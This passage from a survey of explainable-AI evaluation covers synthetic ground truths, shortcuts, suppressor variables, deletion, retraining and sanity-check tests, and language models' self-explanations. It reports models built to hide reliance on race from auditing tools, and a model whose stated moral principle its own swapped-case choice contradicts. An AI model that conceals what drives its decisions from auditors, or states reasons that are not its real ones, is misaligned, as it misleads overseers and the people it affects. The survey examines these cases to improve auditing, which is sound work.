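Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data about Boston house prices, reoffending (COMPAS), home loans (FICO) and handwritten digits (MNIST). Some were generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and the others added up the outputs of small neural networks. The table gives each method's average error as a cosine distance, which is 0 if the contributions are in the right proportions and 1 if they are unrelated to the true ones.

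| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
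| MNIST, networks | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores mostly show that the software calculates SHAP values correctly. When a model adds up one contribution per feature, SHAP by definition returns each contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer added the average back before comparing. SHAPR probably scored lower because it shares credit among correlated features, as its designers intended.

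One feature in the Boston data is calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the neural model used it to predict house prices. SHAP recovered the feature's effect fairly well, LIME captured only its average size, and MAPLE missed it altogether. Someone who relied on MAPLE to check this model for racial bias would therefore not have found it.

### A different truth, a different winner

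Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, generated data from a known rule and then took the right answer from the trained model. For their tabular test, each input had three features between 0 and 1, and its label was "yes" if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

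They trained a neural network on these labels, lowered one feature at a time by 0.01, and treated the change in the network's output as that feature's true importance.

This can be very different from the feature's contribution. For example, if a model outputs the sum itself and the input is 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the three terms are about 0.50, 0.18 and 0.09, so the first feature supplies almost two-thirds of the total. But the first feature is at the peak of the sine curve, where the curve is flat, so lowering it by 0.01 changes the sum only about 1/45 as much as lowering the second by the same amount. The first feature is therefore the most important in Carmichael and Scheirer's sense but the least important in this one.

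The plain gradient did well, as expected on a test with such small changes. The scores below measure how much an explanation's distribution of importance overlaps with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Tabular data | Bird silhouettes | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | – |
| LORE | 0.78 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.38 | – |
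| SHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| RISE | – | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| T-SHAP (better version) | – | – | 0.42 |

LORE bases its explanation on rules that hold near the input, DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a blank input, RISE hides random parts of the input, and T-SHAP adapts SHAP to time series.

The silhouettes came from computer-drawn birds, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured the importance of a beak or wing by removing it. The network's training data included birds with missing parts, so these images were similar to ones it had been trained on. For the time series, the researchers traced each bird's outline and recorded the outline's distance from the centre.

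Even on the silhouettes alone, the ranking of the methods depends on which score is used. LIME had the lowest overlap, but it was the best at giving relevant pixels more importance than randomly chosen ones. On that measure it scored 0.93 and the gradient scored 0.50, where chance is 0.5. LIME's patches separated the bird from the background but were a poor guide to which part of the bird mattered.

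### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the garment. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest versions, it matched the garment 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut. A standard image network trained with the coloured squares relied more on the square than on the garment, even when the two matched only half the time.

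The researchers tested whether people could correct such a model by marking the garment in each training image. Training the network on additional images that showed only the garment raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points once the cue no longer matched the label. Penalising the network during training when its attributions fell outside the garment made the explanations look much better, raising the average share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points. However, it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

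Dembinsky and colleagues compared six explanation methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. They scored fidelity with a deletion test, which checks whether removing the pixels an explanation ranks highest changes the prediction sooner than removing those it ranks lowest. When the background matched the garment 95% of the time, training on garment-only images made the network rely more on the garment and improved its accuracy when the background shortcut was absent, but the fidelity scores of all six methods fell.

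Better model behaviour therefore did not imply higher fidelity, which makes sense because an explanation can be faithful to a bad model. Ranking pixels correctly may even be easier when one small square decides the output than when the network uses a whole garment. The experiment doesn't show which of the six methods is best at finding a planted cue, because the researchers scored the explanations against the garment and by deletion, not against each network's measured reliance on the cue.

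*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar result for recordings of poultry. Explanations that pointed to a planted sound had nearly the same fidelity scores as explanations that pointed to real signs of disease. Those scores were correct if the model relied on the planted sound, because fidelity measures whether an explanation matches the model's reasons, not whether those reasons are good.

An explanation that highlights a shortcut is also weak evidence that the model uses it. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a model that told horses from cars, and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues ran the control experiment in *Feature salience* (2026), training networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. A translucent watermark appeared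 on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. They had a 92% chance of ranking a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat on similar images, but a 79% chance when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The researchers then applied five attribution methods to every network, using test images with and without the watermark.

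Pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present, whether it had been informative or evenly spread during training. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method, while the difference in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps.

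Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. The networks that had never seen a watermark are poor evidence for this, because their score fell from 90% to 87% when half the test images had one, so a faithful explanation should have given the watermark some weight. The networks trained on evenly spread watermarks are better evidence. Their score hardly changed, at 89% with or without watermarks, but the watermark got almost as much attribution as in the networks that had learned the shortcut. Even this isn't conclusive, since a network may need to use the watermark's pixels to cancel out its effect.

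### Suppressor variables

A model can make good use of a feature that has no relation to the target. Suppose a lender wants to estimate applicants' savings from their bank balance and how much of it they are holding for a friend. The friend's money is unrelated to the applicant's savings, so by itself it is useless for the estimate. But subtracting it from the balance gives the savings exactly. An applicant with £10,000 in the bank, including £4,000 of a friend's, has savings of £6,000.

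If the average applicant has a balance of £8,000 and holds £2,000 for a friend, SHAP gives this applicant's balance +£2,000 and the friend's money −£2,000. Both numbers describe the model correctly. Replacing the friend's £4,000 in the application with the average of £2,000 would make the model overestimate the applicant's savings by £2,000. But a reader would be wrong to infer from the −£2,000 that people who hold more money for friends tend to have less of their own.

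The friend's money is a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do with one. In their example, the first feature is the target plus noise and the second is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and the best linear model weights the features in the ratio

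$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and the first feature has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the first feature, which is the only one that carries information about the target. Keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not remove the suppressor.

Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor some importance, and so do deletion tests, because the model predicts worse without it. Counterfactual explanations include it too. If the lender requires savings of £7,000, the smallest change that gets this applicant accepted is to raise the balance by £500 and lower the friend's money by £500. But returning £500 to the friend would also lower the balance by £500, leaving the estimate unchanged. The explanation correctly describes the effect of editing one number in the application,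 but not the effect of the applicant acting on it.

A few methods in Wilming and colleagues' analysis give the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. The output here is the applicant's savings, which don't vary with the friend's money, so the covariance is zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to explanations of single predictions by nonlinear models, and reports fewer attributions to irrelevant features than with other methods.

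Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure changes with age. A good model will then use age to judge whether a patient's pressure is unusual. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. An auditor can't tell which from the attribution. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that the practical effect of such variables is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

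### What counts as the true answer

Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give importance only to features statistically associated with the target. They reason that people want explanations to find faulty data, make discoveries or choose what to change, and that a method which highlights suppressors can't reliably help with any of these.

Tests based on this principle use the data to define the correct explanation. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) trained models on tiny images containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, and counted an explanation as correct if it highlighted the blocks. The average precision of 16 explanation methods fell when neighbouring background pixels were correlated. Transforming the data to remove these correlations restored precision nearly to its level on uncorrelated backgrounds,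 although the improvement varied between methods.

But a model can use the background beside a block to estimate and subtract the background underneath it. An explainer that highlights those background pixels is then right about the model, yet the researchers mark it wrong. The transformation also did not correct any explanation of the original models, because the researchers trained new models on the transformed data.

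The same problem arises without suppressors. Suppose a researcher generates repayment labels from the payslip column in the earlier example, but the trained model uses the identical bank-statement column. An explainer that names the bank-statement column is correct about the model but scores lower for omitting the payslip column. The problem is worse when the model has learned little. Moustafa, in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, generated 4,082 datasets from combinations of 12 rules, trained a model on each, and chose 11 datasets that covered the range from best to worst model performance. The test compares each explanation with the features in the rule that produced the label. On the datasets with the worst performance, the model may not have learned the rule at all, and an explanation that named the rule's features would then be unfaithful.

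Fidelity has to be judged against the model, so a faithful explanation includes any suppressor the model uses. Haufe and colleagues have identified a serious problem with how people interpret attributions, but it doesn't make the attributions false of the model. Their requirement would also exclude some features that do matter to the target. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example of two features that matter only together. If a light is on whenever exactly one of two switches is up, and people set the switches at random, neither switch alone helps predict the light, though the two together determine it.

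Researchers can get the answer from the model by testing directly what it relies on, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did by removing parts of the birds. This works even for an inaccurate model, which was useful because their time-series model was right only about 63% of the time. But researchers still have to choose what to remove and how. In the loan example, a researcher who took the removal figures as the truth would mark SHAP's figures wrong, although they are correct for a different question.

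Researchers can also set the model's workings by hand. In one experiment, *VARSHAP* (2025) uses the formula that generated the data as a model, alongside trained neural networks. The formula needs no training, so there is no doubt about whether training succeeded. But a hand-written formula can only test explainers that work from inputs and outputs, because it has no layers, which methods such as LRP need. It also lacks the redundant, half-learned patterns that make trained networks hard to explain.

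### From small models to large ones

A failure on a simple known model is usually more informative than a success. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their test can identify poor methods but can't prove that a method is faithful for all models. Some failures, however, are due more to the settings than to the method. SHAP scored 0.01 on the time series because it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. T-SHAP, which groups neighbouring steps, scored far better.

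Success on such a test shows that a method can recover one kind of answer under particular conditions. In one study, the gradient's score fell from 0.98 on three tabular features to 0.38 on the silhouettes, even though the kind of right answer was the same. Large networks differ even more from the easy cases. Carmichael and Scheirer's test would be almost uninformative for most of them, because nearly all their features interact. The features would fall into one group, and any explanation with the right total would pass.

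Researchers can test explainers on larger models by planting shortcuts in them, but they then know where to look, unlike someone searching for an unknown fault. The watermark experiment is also a reason to test the explainer on a second model trained without the shortcut. If the explainer highlights the cue just as strongly there, highlighting it in the first model is not evidence that the explainer detected the shortcut. *Scrutinizing XAI* recommends that people simulate realistic data for their own field before they rely on an explainer. A hospital might add artificial lesions to real scans, which would be more realistic than coloured squares but would still cover only the faults that somebody thought to plant.

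## Tests that change the input or the model and watch the output

Most models that people want explained have no readable formula to check an explanation against, so researchers test fidelity indirectly. If an explanation attributes an applicant's score to income, removing the income should change the score, and scrambling what the model learned should change the explanation. Researchers can choose from many tests. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, not all of them about fidelity, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

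### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

DeYoung and colleagues introduced sufficiency and comprehensiveness in 2020 to test rationales for models that read text. Let x be the input, s(x) the probability that the model gives to its own prediction, and R the words in the rationale. Sufficiency is the fall in that probability when the model sees only R:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

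Comprehensiveness, a deletion test, is the fall when the model sees everything except R:

$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because it supports the prediction on its own, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the prediction weakens without it. The rationales under comparison should be equally long, since one that includes the whole input has a perfect sufficiency score of zero. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

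Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the words makes the model more confident. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies both measures to language models after removing some of their attention layers, and treats negative comprehensiveness as a sign that the explanation may be unfaithful.

Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity in 2019 to test the numbers in an attribution, and not just which features come top. Let φ be the list of attributions and I a random change that the researcher subtracts from the input. Then

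$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

φᵀI is the fall that the attributions predict in the score, and the expression in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is perfect.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even for a tiny model. Suppose a model scores reviews as s = 0.6 max(A, B) + 0.3C, where A and B represent two words of praise, either of which has the full effect alone, and C represents a remark about the price. All three features are present, so each equals 1 and the score is 0.9. Removing a feature sets its value to 0.

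| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.3 |

Keeping only A lowers the score by 0.3 and keeping only C lowers it by 0.6, so A is the better rationale according to sufficiency. Removing A doesn't change the score, because B has the same effect, while removing C lowers it by 0.3, so C is better according to comprehensiveness. Longer rationales don't solve the problem, since the two tests also rank the two-word rationales in the table in opposite orders. Both results are correct, because A is enough for most of the score even though the score doesn't depend on it.

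Which of two attributions has the lower infidelity can depend on which changes the researcher makes. For A, B and C, the losses from removing each feature alone are 0, 0 and 0.3, while the SHAP values are 0.3 each. If the researcher removes one feature at a time, the removal losses have an infidelity of 0 and the SHAP values 0.06. If the researcher removes two at a time, the removal losses score 0.12 and the SHAP values are better, at 0.06.

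Some tests are too easy for certain methods. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers sometimes score attributions by whether their sum equals the change in output, a test that SHAP passes by construction.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first for the same output. In their four-feature example, removing the features one at a time lowers a score of 20 by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation made up of exactly those numbers has zero infidelity. But the model scores only 1 with just the explanation's top two features and still scores 6 without them, so this explanation ranks last of the three compared on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The example is invented, so it can't show how often such reversals happen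 in trained models.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A text model trained on whole sentences will still produce an output when half the words are missing, but that output may not be sensible. If the score falls in a deletion test, the cause could therefore be the loss of important words or the strangeness of the remaining text. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019.

How unrealistic an input becomes when a feature is removed depends on what replaces that feature, a choice SHAP also requires. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) use a fixed baseline for simplicity and note that random values from other inputs can produce unrealistic combinations. For instance, an applicant with a large mortgage might get a tiny income. Values that fit the remaining features avoid this, but the replacement income is then based partly on the mortgage,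 so it restores some of the removed information.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) separates improbable inputs from impossible ones. In tests on the Adult dataset of census records, two programs for generating altered inputs often gave negative values to quantities that can't be negative. Preserving the correlations between features made improbable combinations less common but did not rule out impossible values. The paper also points out that odd inputs are not wrong in themselves. A researcher may want to know how a model handles them, but the resulting explanation should not be presented as describing how the model treats ordinary people.

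Inputs unlike the data can change a test's result. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses models that rely on a protected attribute, such as race, for every realistic input but switch to a harmless feature when an input looks unlike the data. SHAP and LIME can give misleading explanations of such models. For real people, the correct explanation names the protected attribute. The paper tries two tests, PGI and PGU, that add random noise to the input. PGI changes the features that an explanation ranks highest and counts a large change in output as good. PGU changes all the remaining features and counts a small change in output as good. PGU failed to pick out the correct explanation in 7 of 10 cases, and PGI failed in 3 of 10. An auditor who relied on either test could approve an explanation that hides discrimination.

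Those models were built to deceive, but ordinary choices of procedure can also affect the results. In *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), revealing patches of an image in nested steps raised the model's total response by roughly 80%. Most of the increase came from what the paper calls contradiction and fragility rather than evidence.

Researchers have proposed several repairs that need fairly little computation. Dembinsky and colleagues list one that divides the change in output by the size of the change in input. This accounts for how much the input changed, but even a small change can produce an input unlike the training data. Another repair is to correct the model's confidence. A well-calibrated classifier that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, and *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the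 Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) finds that common classifiers for images and tables are badly calibrated on altered inputs. After its correction, ReCalX, explanations were more robust and better at identifying the features that the model needs to perform well. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also uses calibration to reduce the bias that missing features cause. Correcting the confidence helps, but it doesn't train a model to classify images that are half missing.

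### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, called remove and retrain (ROAR). The researcher deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, low accuracy should mean that those pixels carried the information. For many popular explanation methods, deleting the highest-ranked pixels reduced accuracy no more than deleting pixels at random.

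Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, got a similar result on three small image datasets. When they deleted 90% of the pixels in the order given by gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, all three methods did worse than random deletion. They blame the test, ROAR, because it checks whether an explanation identifies all the useful information in the data, while an attribution is supposed to describe what one model uses.

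In the example of the lender with two identical income columns, Model A uses only the payslip column, and a faithful explanation shows this. ROAR deletes that column and trains a new model, which learns to use the bank-statement column and is just as accurate as before. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the correct explanation gets the worst possible score.

Cai and colleagues also identify a subtler leak, which comes from features with negative attributions. Suppose a network sorts photographs of ten kinds of animal, with 100 photographs of each, and a collar is visible in 60 of the dogs, 40 of the cats and no other animal. When a photograph could show either a dog or a cat, the collar counts for "dog" and against "cat". ROAR deletes the features with the highest attributions first, so it deletes the collars on the dogs and leaves those on the cats. This raises the chance that an animal with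 a visible collar is a cat from 40% to 100%. Because the deletion itself reveals the label, the retrained network can keep its accuracy high, and the explanation gets a poor score.

Ranking the pixels by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign, prevents this leak. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, it lowered accuracy to 6% below the result of random deletion. But it doesn't help with the duplicate columns, so they mainly recommend the reverse procedure, keep and retrain, which keeps the highest-ranked features and deletes the rest. High accuracy then indicates a good explanation. An explanation that ranks the payslip column first now gets the top score, because the new model can predict accurately from that column alone.

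A false explanation that names the bank-statement column also gets a perfect score. Any test that trains a new model from scratch has this weakness, because it measures the accuracy of the new model, not the one being explained. The version by Cai and colleagues that needs the least computation reduces the problem by retraining only the final layer of the original network. If the earlier layers don't use the bank-statement column, the final layer can't recover it. This version also ran 100 times faster than full retraining, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes.

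In the "keep" tests, integrated gradients came first on all three small datasets, whereas under ROAR it had come first on one and last on another. Cai and colleagues take this as support for their tests, because theory predicts that integrated gradients should do best. But on SwinT, a larger network that classifies everyday photographs, integrated gradients did about as badly as random selection. There they looked for the fault in the explanation method rather than the test, which is a little circular, because they had used the method's good results to support the test.

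They do have an independent reason to suspect integrated gradients. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the gradient is always zero. Both features therefore get zero attribution, although setting either one alone to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points along the line largely restored the method's performance on SwinT, which fits this diagnosis. They suggest that a long stretch of the line where the output barely responds to the input could be another cause.

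### Training a model to expect missing words

Developers can also train a model to handle missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learned by filling in blanks. The training program replaced random words, anywhere from none to all of them, with a marker that means "nothing here". To find out how much a word matters, a user replaces it with the same marker and measures the change in the model's score for the output. Because the model saw such gaps throughout its training, its response is less likely to be a reaction to strange input.

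Madsen and colleagues build this into their definition of fidelity, which has two conditions. Agreement requires that the change an attribution predicts and the change that actually happens differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ξ:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

A test is valid only if the model's training covered the kind of change the test makes. By this standard, an ordinary deletion test on an ordinary model is invalid, even when the explanation's scores closely match the changes in the output.

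The performance loss seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. People who already have a model can't use this method without changing it, though an earlier paper by Madsen and others applied the masking idea during fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage of training.

Familiar blanks solve only one of the two problems. The review formula handles zeros well, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness still give conflicting results for it. Measuring one blank at a time also doesn't show what several blanks will do together. Masking A alone or B alone doesn't change the score, so adding the two measurements predicts no loss, but masking both lowers the score by 0.6.

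### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the model rather than the input. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. If the map stays the same while the network loses everything it learned, the map can't be describing what the network learned. In another check, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but could only guess the labels of new ones, so their maps should also have differed from those of a properly trained network.

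Plain gradients passed these checks, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided BackProp failed. It works like the plain gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps cleaner. Those maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided BackProp, also failed.

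Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the weights of several layers had been randomized, so a viewer might have noticed nothing wrong. But the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original almost as soon as the randomization began. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite later work in which integrated gradients passed the test once researchers took the signs into account.

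Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map from a trained network and a map from a random one could both be right to highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should change. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object in these tasks.

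Much of this evidence is example images from simple, artificial tasks, but it shows that Guided BackProp can respond to what a network has learned, which the original check seemed to rule out. Yona and Greenfeld also worry that a carefully designed version of the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried passed.

A stronger criticism is that the check can reward noise. It often measures how alike two maps are by their structural similarity, a score that depends on the covariance between them. Binder and colleagues prove that maps of unrelated random noise get very low similarity scores, so a method that outputs only noise would do extremely well on the check. This helps explain why plain gradients, which are noisy in deep networks, do so well on it.

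They also argue that a faithful map should often stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface can't affect the output, whatever random weights the upper layers have. When they scrambled only the upper layers of one network, its maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and not the water. In a network with connections that skip over layers, scrambling one layer left the output scores strongly correlated with the originals.

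In Binder and colleagues' own deletion test, which replaced regions of an image with blurred copies, Guided BackProp and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods. They had ranked below the gradient methods in the weight check. Several members of the team helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but that doesn't affect the validity of their theorem about noise.

The argument about lower layers applies only while those layers keep their learned weights, so it doesn't explain why Guided BackProp's maps stayed much the same after the entire network was scrambled. That result is still a good reason not to use Guided BackProp to look for faults in a similar network, though the failure may not carry over to every network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the check to several networks that locate objects in pictures, and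 singles out one on which a variant of Guided BackProp fails. The check can therefore expose a bad combination of method and model, but passing it proves little, and how much a map changes is a poor basis for ranking methods.

### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to make sense of the disagreements among tests that change the input. They show that each test consists of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. In symbols, the fidelity of an explanation e is

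$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega)\,]$$

where ν is the set of comparisons with their probabilities, ℓ is the mark for each comparison ω, and 𝒜 is the rule for combining the marks. They rewrite eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

| Test | What the researcher changes | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
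| Infidelity | The input, by random amounts | Output changes as the attributions predict | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features | Output falls more when the attributions are larger | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The named features | Output falls | One comparison |
| Perturbation curve | The top features, in growing sets | Output falls | Average |
| PGI | The top features, by adding noise | Output changes in either direction | Average |
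| Sufficiency | Everything except the named features | Output stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion curve | A blurred image, by restoring top features | Output becomes high | Average |
| PGU | Everything except the top features, by adding noise | Output stays the same | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that fidelity tests disagree mostly because they test different claims, not because one of them is wrong. An explanation has fidelity if the claim it expresses about the model is true, but a rationale leaves that claim unstated. The rationale "A" could mean that A is enough to support the score, which is largely true of the review formula, or that the score depends on A, which is false. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness the second. Better measurement can't settle which claim a rationale expresses, so Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the person using a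 test has to justify it by the explanation's form, the rules that govern the explanation and its purpose.

This seems right about the review formula. Sufficiency tests whether the review contained enough praise to justify its score, while comprehensiveness helps someone find which word to delete to lower the score, and deleting A would not help them. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, takes a compatible view for medical devices. It proposes a report card for explanation methods that states the audience, the task and the model, and scores fidelity separately from plausibility.

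Alkhatib and Lowry decide in advance that an explanation of an image should be sufficient, meaning that the model predicts the same class from the highlighted region alone. They then use a separate set of images to choose a cut-off for the attributions, so that the highlighted region fails to preserve the prediction at most, say, 10% of the time. A poor explainer can still meet this target, but only by highlighting far more of the image, perhaps all of it. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble those used to set the cut-off, and it applies to only one way of blanking out the rest of the image. It does not establish whether the prediction depends on the highlighted region.

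Other researchers think the tests are bad. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and others, which concluded that some fidelity measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which applied reliability checks from psychology to measures for saliency maps and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity. That finding could mean that the tests are bad or that they test different claims.

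Several tests had reasonable aims but failed to meet them, and these failures are much harder to attribute to a difference of purpose. PGU missed the correct explanation in most cases when the models behaved differently on unrealistic inputs, and that result is of no use to an auditor who wants to know how a model treats real people. Explanations scored poorly under ROAR because its own deletions revealed the labels. In the weight check, noise can score better than a faithful map.

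Shanklin and colleagues don't deny that this can happen. Their analysis leaves out tests that retrain or scramble the model, and they treat the question of which claim to test as coming before the question of whether the measurement is reliable. They also allow that some choices, such as the value that replaces a missing feature, could belong to either question. A good purpose is therefore necessary but not sufficient to justify a test. For example, a lender with good reason to use comprehensiveness still has to show that the model responds sensibly when features are missing.

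Purpose doesn't always settle the choice either. When Shanklin and colleagues applied their analysis to the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, it supported some choices and left others open. Vendors can exploit this by reporting sufficiency if their explanation names A, or comprehensiveness if it names C, so that two rivals can each truthfully advertise the more faithful explanation. Buyers can guard against this by specifying the claim and the test before they see any scores.

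## Behavioural tests of language models' explanations of themselves

A language model can be asked why it gave an answer, and it will write a reason in ordinary prose. A model that approves a loan might give the applicant's steady income and good credit history as its reasons. This self-explanation reads like a bespoke explanation because it is fluent and fits the case, but the model wrote it and nobody has checked it.

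A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by repeatedly predicting a suitable next piece of text, and nothing in this process guarantees fidelity. SHAP has to run the model on altered inputs, and XPLAIN looked up a record of how it had built the program, but a language model can write a reason without doing either. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that developers train these models to imitate people explaining human decisions. A loan officer would probably mention income and credit history, so the model might too, whatever led it to approve the loan. The model can draw on some of the internal values it computed earlier, so its explanation could reflect them, but ordinary training doesn't require this.

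In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-5.2's response to a driving dilemma in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have decided both cases, even though it sounds reasonable.

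### Changing the reasons a model cites

The main test of a self-explanation is to change the input features the model cites as reasons and see whether its answer changes as the explanation implies. A cited reason could be necessary, meaning the answer would change without it, or sufficient, meaning the answer would stay the same even if little else were known. In the loan example with an approval line of 4, a steady income is necessary but not sufficient for the applicant who has both advantages.

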